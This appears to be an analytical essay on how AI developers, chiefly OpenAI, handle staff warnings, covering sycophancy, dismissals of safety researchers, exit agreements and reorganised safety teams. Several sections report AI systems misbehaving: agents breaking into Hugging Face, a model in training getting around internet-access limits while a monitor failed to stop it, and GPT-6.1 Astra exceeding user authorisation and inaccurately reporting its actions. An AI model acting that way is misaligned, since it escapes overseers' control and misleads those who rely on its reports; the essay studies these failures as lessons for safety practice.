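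OpenAI changed its release rules after the update. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and the company used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

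These rules directly address what went wrong, but the review did not specify who would make the final decision or how strong a tester's doubt had to be. The commercial pressure also continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users thought it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

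### Warnings about Grok

Staff at Elon Musk's companies also reported warnings that had little effect. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the AI developer xAI built image editing into the social network X in December 2025. Two people told the reporters that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI, where the AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

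The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. Neither xAI nor X answered the Post's questions, though xAI later advertised more safety jobs. Musk had been promoting "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in early January than in the same period in December, so managers who judged Grok by its popularity would have thought it was doing well during the scandal.

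Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in retaliation for raising safety concerns (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim says the firing came in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately comment. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba resisted it. Former employees cited in The Decoder instead blamed Musk, and one said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

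### How often testers are right

At Google, OpenAI and X, people raised concerns before the release, and managers went ahead anyway. These cases exaggerate how much of the problem at AI developers is poor listening, because journalists would have had no note or Slack channel to find if every tester had kept quiet. The cases therefore cannot show that silence is rare, and the remarks about futility at Google and "shutting up" at xAI suggest that it is not.

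Launches that go well despite testers' doubts seldom make the news. Suppose a company makes 100 launches, testers object to 30, and four fail, including three that testers objected to. Only three of the 30 objections came before a failure, but a reporter who looks into the four failures will find an ignored warning in three and may conclude that testers are usually right. The objections are still useful, because launches with one failed seven times as often as launches without one (10% against 1.4%). Those figures would justify a closer look at every launch that testers object to, but probably not cancelling them all.

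Caution can also be mistaken. In 2019 OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and others replicated it within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Google may have prevented some harm by refusing to release its early chatbots, but it also gave OpenAI and Microsoft an opportunity.

OpenAI could estimate how good its testers' hunches are by comparing what they thought of each GPT-4o update before release with how it behaved afterwards. It had released five major updates by May 2025. The March version would be a useful check because Altman later said it was too sycophantic as well, and neither the company's review nor the Times investigation mentions any tester objecting to it.

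## OpenAI's exit agreements and dismissals of safety researchers

The testers who doubted GPT-4o's April 2025 update were overruled, but no one has reported that they were penalised. By contrast, people who left OpenAI before late May 2024 risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company afterwards.

### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested over several years. Employees have earned their equity once it vests, and they normally keep it after leaving. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI set a further condition for keeping it.

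People who resigned from OpenAI received exit documents that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. They also could not tell anyone they had made the promise. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity. Some of the documents gave people only seven days to decide.

OpenAI also had leverage over former employees because it controlled when they could sell their equity. It was a private company, so staff could generally sell only when it arranged a sale to investors, and its documents let it exclude people from these sales. A former employee could therefore keep the equity but have no way to turn it into money.

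Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The threat could also grow after someone left, because the equity at risk could rise in value. In an invented example, an engineer earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million of equity that vests evenly over four years. An engineer who leaves after three years loses the unvested $500,000, as at most companies. The exit agreement also puts the vested $1.5 million, or five years' salary, at risk. If the engineer sees a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel the vested equity over a critical interview, giving the interview has an expected cost of $150,000. If the company's value then triples, the expected cost rises to $450,000.

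Most penalties for speaking up end when people resign, because an employer cannot demote or dismiss someone who has left. OpenAI's exit agreements, however, attached a heavy penalty to resigning and then publishing the reasons.

### What OpenAI withdrew

The day after Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. He may have signed them without reading the clauses, so it remains unclear how much he knew.

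Later in May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released them from the promise not to criticise OpenAI, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and dropped the promise from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI did not publish how many people had signed the exit agreements or how many still had mutual agreements. Its pledge not to cancel equity did not by itself guarantee that former staff could take part in future share sales. They could now criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep confidential information secret and judge for themselves which facts they could use.

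While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not tell what a former employee's silence or praise meant. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build such systems safely. He may well have meant it, but readers who knew about the agreements had reason to discount praise from departing employees.

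Leike was much less friendly, writing in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and his team had struggled to get enough computing power. In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined a rival, Anthropic, which gives sceptics some reason to discount his criticism too, though he made it before the move became public.

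Kokotajlo described a similar loss of trust. "They are recklessly racing to be the first there," he said of his former employer in a New York Times interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. DesPardes' *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, a repost of a Vox article, quotes a person with inside knowledge who described safety-minded employees' trust in Altman as "collapsing bit by bit".

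When the board dismissed Altman six months earlier, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer notes that the company's commercial prospects made their equity worth millions of dollars. Many may simply have thought the board was wrong. But when employees hold equity, a warning that delays a product can cost both the speaker and their colleagues money.

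### A memo, a leak and two dismissals

In April 2024, a month before Leike resigned, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers for allegedly leaking confidential information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. The other was Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Little is public about Izmailov's case.

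Aschenbrenner has described his dismissal from OpenAI in detail. He wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with members of the board. The company gave him a warning for this. It later dismissed him over a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers some months earlier. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed the one sensitive detail he found, and that sharing such documents for feedback was normal at the time. He also said the company told him that it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

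OpenAI disputed this, and a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. His account implies that he suffered retaliation for escalating a concern to the body responsible for overseeing the company, while OpenAI's implies that he lost his job for sending out a document he had no authority to share. Both sides agree that he sent the document, but they disagree about whether it was confidential.

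### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that stop people criticising them over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
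2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise risks publicly, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

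An OpenAI spokeswoman agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said the company would keep working with governments and others. OpenAI had also created its own anonymous hotline, but this met only part of the second request, because the signers also wanted a route to people outside the company.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because employees would have to judge for themselves whether the other channels had failed. Someone whose managers had listened and disagreed might wrongly conclude that those channels had failed. A company could reduce that risk by offering an independent body whose decision both sides agreed to accept as final, but the body would have to decide before the product went on sale.

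Platformer found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers may have offered so little because of their confidentiality duties, but those duties also leave outsiders unable to tell whether a warning was suppressed or just vague.

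Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on research into risks. By then, about half of the company's safety staff had left over a few months. Those departures may have made the company less candid even if nobody who stayed became more afraid, because people who leave over safety are probably among the most likely to speak up.

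### Three more dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, examine its internal records. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

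Korbak, Wang and Balesni shared an interest in monitorability, the ability to catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes each person's work. Korbak had looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to preserve monitorability. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI employees used in a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

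They had also spoken out publicly. On 10 September Balesni wrote that there was more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. The next day Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no report linking such remarks to the dismissals.

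The company's investigation reportedly began with a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about the design of Astra, which was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning less visible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. Its security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats. Some had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

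OpenAI said on 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

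The researchers called the reasons a pretext. Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said he had received nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

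| Disputed matter | OpenAI's position | The researchers' account | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak about Astra's design | Reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source | They were not the source, and the article harmed their own work | Who the source was |
| Signal chats with Greenblatt | Considered Signal unapproved, but said its use was not the only reason | Their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs | What the messages contained |
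| Korbak's contact with METR | Did not publicly link the dismissals to it | OpenAI told Korbak it was the reason | Which message broke which rule |
| An executive's email | Has not publicly described this incident | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether company records support her |

The researchers' denial that they leaked to The Information does not rebut the later report about Greenblatt, because a person could send design details to a trusted researcher without talking to a journalist. Korbak and colleagues published their letter two weeks before the Journal's report on Signal and did not mention the app. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies.

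OpenAI cites its written policies, while the researchers cite the working norms of the time. Both could be right if staff routinely shared more than the rules allowed. In that case, the company could punish almost anyone who worked with outsiders, and its choice of whom to punish would matter more than whether that person had broken a rule. The researchers also said OpenAI was still writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way.

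Aschenbrenner's case centred on a similar question. He and Balesni each removed what they considered sensitive before sending material out, but OpenAI's rules may not have left that judgement to them. A safety researcher naturally considers whether a detail could help someone cause harm. A company also worries about helping competitors, and a detail can be useful to them even if it poses no safety risk.

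OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing its evidence. A full description of the leaked material could reveal the secret, and employers usually keep personnel matters private. But OpenAI could still give the three a written explanation. The disappearing messages also hurt their case, because nobody can now use them as evidence of innocence.

The strongest evidence for either account would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material but had never argued about safety. Retaliation would be more likely if any of them had received only a warning, and less likely if OpenAI had dismissed them too. Neither side has produced such evidence, so outsiders have no good basis for deciding between the two accounts.

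The three researchers asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and keep its promise to give outside auditors employee-like access. In a memo, the research leader strongly agreed with these recommendations. On 23 October EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors but had not said when they would start. Those contracts would address one of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR.

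### What colleagues learn

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, but no published survey measures how common this fear is. OpenAI disputes their account of the reasons for the dismissals. The 394 signatures on the July petition suggest that many staff were willing to speak publicly at the time. A similar count now would help somewhat to show whether they still are, though people may sign a petition and still hesitate to object to a particular release.

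The dismissals can make colleagues more cautious whether or not they believe the researchers, since even a justified dismissal can scare people, as at Millstone. An OpenAI employee who thinks the three researchers probably broke a rule still does not know which one.

That uncertainty affects people whose job is to talk to outsiders most. Suppose an employee has 50 conversations a year with outside auditors, and each has a 1% chance of later being called a violation by the company. If the chances are independent, the employee has a 39% chance of being accused of at least one violation that year (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If clearer rules cut the risk to 0.1% per conversation, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. The employee could also lower the risk by talking to auditors less often, but the auditors would then learn less.

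People also interpret a new dismissal in light of earlier ones. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by August the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, had also left. These cases may have little in common, but an employee who hears about them one after another may see a pattern, and the company can seldom publish enough about each to show that there isn't one.

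Colleagues can also teach each other that dissent is honourable. When Elon Musk was leaving OpenAI in 2018, a researcher challenged him about the safety of his plans to develop AI faster elsewhere, and Musk called the researcher a jackass. Colleagues later turned the insult into a "jackass for safety" trophy, which was included in the evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews that people feared being labelled a "troublemaker". A trophy directly addresses that fear because it shows the person who spoke up, and everyone else, that the group does not share the leader's contempt. But the gesture was easier to make because the leader was leaving, and a trophy does not protect people from someone who can fire them.

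### Keeping secrets without deterring warnings

OpenAI has real secrets to protect. The design of a leading model could save a rival months of work, and some of the company's information could help attackers. Free Press Journal reported that police arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI weeks before the October dismissals, on an allegation of bugging an executive meeting room. If a company ignored leaks whenever the suspect worked on safety, anyone planning to leak would have a good reason to raise a safety concern first.

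Clear permission for outside conversations would help both the company and its staff. The company could list the organisations staff may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the people who can approve an exception within a day. It could also provide a messaging system that keeps records, so that an accused employee has evidence of what they sent. But staff would lose some of the informality that makes these conversations useful. A researcher with a half-formed worry may be more candid with an outside friend than on a channel the company's lawyers can read.

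The rules should also distinguish the hazard from the design, so that an employee could tell an auditor that a new model is harder to monitor, and how much harder, without describing the technique that makes it so. Sometimes the auditor may need to know the technique to judge whether the company can fix the problem. In those cases, the company could give the auditor access under a confidentiality agreement, as banks do with their accountants.

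Dismissals need review before they take effect, as at Millstone, preferably by someone outside the chain of command. OpenAI's board could confidentially give an independent reviewer the evidence and the penalties for similar breaches by staff who had not raised concerns. If a suspected leak were urgent, the company could suspend the employee's access but keep paying them during the review. The reviewer could then tell staff whether the penalty was consistent with earlier ones without revealing the confidential information.

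## OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The breach was serious but did limited immediate harm, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. Independent researchers also found several security flaws at OpenAI, which at first dismissed them. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

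The two employees put their concern in writing to people who could act on it, so the problem was not that they stayed silent or only hinted. The reported reply was about the schedule and did not address whether the security was good enough. Almost any concern can be turned down by pointing to a release date, so an employee who gets that answer may conclude that no warning would have worked.

Any earlier warning about security will look prescient after a break-in, so the emails count as a prediction of this one only to the extent that they were specific.

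Deadlines did a different kind of damage here than in the launches of Bard and GPT-4o, where staff worried about what a product would do after its release. At Hugging Face the harm came from a test, before any release, so an employee who saved a concern for the launch review would have raised it too late. Someone also needs to ask the people running a test whether the test itself is safe, which is awkward when those colleagues think of testing as the safety work.

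The break-in seems to have alarmed OpenAI's researchers. "There's a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers," Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Shipper does not work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand. In August OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, its next model, because of what it might do in cyberattacks. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading AI developer had publicly slowed work on a model for that reason.

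### Calvin French-Owen's year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, gave a more favourable account of the company. He had been deeply conflicted about leaving, according to TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed and X obsession*, and published his recollections soon afterwards. He thought well of the people he met and wrote that safety got more attention than outsiders might guess.

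He also described a company under strain. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees in a year, according to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*. Its engineers built and released Codex, a coding tool, in seven weeks, working past 11 p.m. and at weekends. Staff could start projects without waiting for permission, so different teams sometimes wrote the same code.

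That freedom helps engineers build things, including new safety tests, more than it helps them stop another team's launch, which requires authority no matter how enthusiastic they are. A company can therefore be very open to ideas from junior staff and still be hard for them to slow down.

The growth could also weaken warnings. If nobody had left that year, two-thirds of the staff at the end of it would have been there for less than twelve months. New employees often do not know who can delay a release or which odd results are normal. French-Owen, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that a big training run brings "weird edge cases and things you didn't expect". An engineer who expects surprises in every run may find it harder to recognise a serious one.

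French-Owen left a year before the break-in. His good opinion of his colleagues does not conflict with the account of the ignored emails, since well-meaning people can dismiss a warning because they have promised to meet a deadline.

### Moving safety into research

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff twice in July 2026. First it put the safety teams under Mia Glaese and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over his role, at first temporarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that the company had now placed safety under a research leader twice in less than two years.

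At the end of the month, OpenAI divided up the work of its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, saying it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

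| Date | Team | What happened | What its leaders did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | It ended when its leader left | Miles Brundage resigned |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then left in July |
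| July 2026 | Safety systems | It moved under a research leader | Johannes Heidecke left |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | OpenAI divided its work by type of risk | Dylan Scandinaro moved to studying self-improving AI |

The leaders in the table left for different reasons, and not always in protest. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run preparedness before Scandinaro, gave up the job to become an intern elsewhere in the company because he wanted to build things again. But frequent turnover makes it harder to escalate concerns, whatever the cause, because an engineer worried about a model has to know whom to tell, and a new head of safety has had little time to learn which engineers tend to be right.

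Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the first change in a memo to staff, writing that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that sees a model only shortly before release can do little except approve it or object, and by then colleagues have announced dates and booked computers. A team involved while researchers are still choosing how to train the model can suggest changes that take almost no extra work.

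A similar argument supports splitting up preparedness. The people who write risk assessments in a central team are seldom those who work most closely with the models, and warnings sent to such a team can be filed without anyone acting on them. A cybersecurity specialist who sits with the engineers may hear about an odd result the same afternoon.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. When research and safety report to different people, a serious disagreement between them has to go to someone above both. A single vice president responsible for both can settle it alone, and the chief executive and the board may never learn of it.

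Both sides could be right, because one is talking about whether a safety team learns of a problem and the other about whether it gets action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team inside research learns of 90% of serious problems in time and gets action on half of those, while a separate team learns of only 50% but gets action on 90% of those. Each team then gets action on 45% of all serious problems. If pressure to launch means the inside team gets action on only 30% of the problems it learns of, its total falls to 27%.

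Other organisations in this position moved safety staff further from the managers responsible for the schedule. NASA did so after Columbia, and Boeing put its authorised representatives under separate management. Yet separation did not help on the night before Challenger's launch, when nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call. OpenAI's arrangement makes that failure less likely. It gives less protection against what happened to the two employees who emailed executives, who were heard early enough but overruled because of a release date.

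Commercial pressure may also have influenced the reorganisation. OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, described splitting up its preparedness team as streamlining. The Next Web found no job losses from the split. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. Nothing public shows that he meant safety work, but safety staff could still wonder whether theirs counted as a side quest.

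### David Robinson's resignation

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its safety framework, led work on transparency and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which explains why he resigned.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes Robinson, who is not a programmer, as a link between the teams that built the models and the interested public. He joined in 2023 sceptical of both grand promises about AI and predictions of catastrophe, but came to think he could not rule catastrophe out, which makes him harder to dismiss as someone who arrived expecting the worst. But he depended on specialists to tell him how dangerous a model was, so he is a better witness to the pace of launches than to the technical risks.

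He criticized the way OpenAI works more than its people. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). French-Owen, who liked the company, described a similar mix of good intentions and haste.

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards when they appear. He accepted that the company had "thrived by trial and error", but argued that this method makes failures inevitable and that their stakes grow as the models become more capable. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carries Bloomberg's summary of this argument.

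If each launch had a 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches would be about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). That may be acceptable if the failures are small and each one teaches the company something. But if those lessons halve the chance of failure to 5% while more capable models raise the harm of a failure from 10 units to 30, the expected harm per launch rises from 1 unit to 1.5. Trial and error remains a good method only as long as the lessons reduce the chance of failure faster than the harm of each failure grows, and it stops working if one failure is so bad that nobody can learn from it.

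Robinson cited evidence that OpenAI was already falling behind. After the break-in, the company strengthened its controls, but they failed again when a model in training got around a limit on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as it was designed to. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay.

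He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or protecting the financial system from collapse. He wanted AI developers to borrow those industries' layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Second, he demanded better science, arguing that before building much stronger systems, developers should be able to show that a model makes safe choices even when nobody is watching.

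Robinson doubted that these changes could start inside OpenAI because people there were too busy sprinting to consider them. Lack of time is a more specific obstacle than fear or a sense of futility. An engineer who has just finished one launch and is already late for the next may have no time to write down what was wrong with the first, even if they are protected from retaliation.

People who knew the company disagreed about the essay. Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI for almost nine years, agreed with its central criticism that safety practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, compared AI's progress over a few years to a leap from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. He pointed out that aviation had decades to learn its safety lessons from painful accidents. A commentator known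 as roon called iterative deployment a huge success.

Barak's comparison supports Robinson's view that AI developers cannot safely learn as aviation did, but it also means that the experts Robinson wanted to hire got much of their knowledge by trial and error. Such experts also do not always prevent failures. NASA, Boeing and the owner of Davis-Besse all employed people with long experience of dangerous technology, but their managers still came to accept warning signs or put the schedule first. Such experts would probably help OpenAI most with problems that resemble ones they know, such as an alarm that does not trigger a shutdown, and less with how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

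Many readers questioned Robinson's motives instead. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some wanted everyone who leaves an AI developer for reasons of conscience to disclose how much of its equity they hold and how much they have sold. Others replied that people without money do not dare to speak. The size of Robinson's holdings would help readers judge what he risked, but would not affect the accuracy of his account of the launches.

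OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The company had held back a model five days before the essay appeared, which supports this claim. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

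### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was releasing models very quickly in September 2026. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a couple of weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Jain, the head of safety, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within what its users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet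 the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

The two faults are worse together. A user can correct a model that oversteps its limits if it admits doing so, and a model that reports badly does less damage if it stays within its limits.

The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. The public accounts do not name them or report whether anyone in the company argued for launching anyway. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. A board committee has the final say on safety decisions. Paul Christiano, who had written of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, had joined it on 9 September. It is unclear whether the committee took part in this decision.

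There is much less evidence here than for most of the launches that went ahead. When a company overrules a warning, reporters have emails, message threads and angry former employees as sources, but people whose warnings are accepted have little reason to talk to the press. This is unfortunate because other companies could learn more from how these researchers succeeded than from another account of an overruled warning.

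### What made the difference

Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, good test results outweighed testers' hunch that something was wrong. But with GPT-6.1 Astra, the test results were bad, so anyone who wanted to launch had to argue for discounting them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release, so a researcher who found deception in 2026 could cite that promise as well as the test results.

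This makes tests and rules the best-supported explanation, at least for the immediate decision. They are also consistent with the failure of the earlier security warnings, because an employee who emails an executive about weak security usually has no score to show that it has fallen below an agreed limit.

Comparing each model with its predecessor, however, can let safety decline gradually. Suppose a company lets each new model do up to two points worse than the last on a 100-point safety test. After ten releases the score could have fallen by 20 points without any release breaking the rule, so the rule itself would normalise deviance. Jain spoke of a bar, which suggests a fixed standard. But the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also behaved badly in testing. On the day that OpenAI shelved its successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks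 in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret.

Outside scrutiny probably mattered too. By late September OpenAI had disclosed several incidents involving its agents, members of Congress had demanded answers, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company on other matters. Another incident, with a model that had failed its safety tests, would have been very hard to defend, especially just before a stock market listing. But nobody outside seems to have ordered the company to stop. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral".

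Jackson gives OpenAI credit for making the announcement despite the disadvantages to the company. It came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its model was, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

Cancelling the release may have hurt OpenAI less than it seemed to. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and it planned to keep improving the same underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company that releases something every few weeks can cancel one release more easily than NASA could give up a date that a whole space station seemed to depend on. But releasing that often also leaves less time to test each model, which could lead to both more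 cancellations and more missed faults.

The hardest question is whether the culture had changed. Researchers were willing to report bad results, and somebody with power listened. That would be expected in a good culture, but it might also have happened in a poor one, because launching that month would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation. Robinson, who had recently left the company, still thought its culture was broken.

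Caution after an accident can wear off, as it did at NASA, so a quieter period would better test whether OpenAI has changed. The case for a real change will be much stronger if OpenAI shelves a model when no break-in is in the news and a rival has just launched. It would be stronger still if OpenAI did so because of a tester's doubt rather than two failed evaluations.

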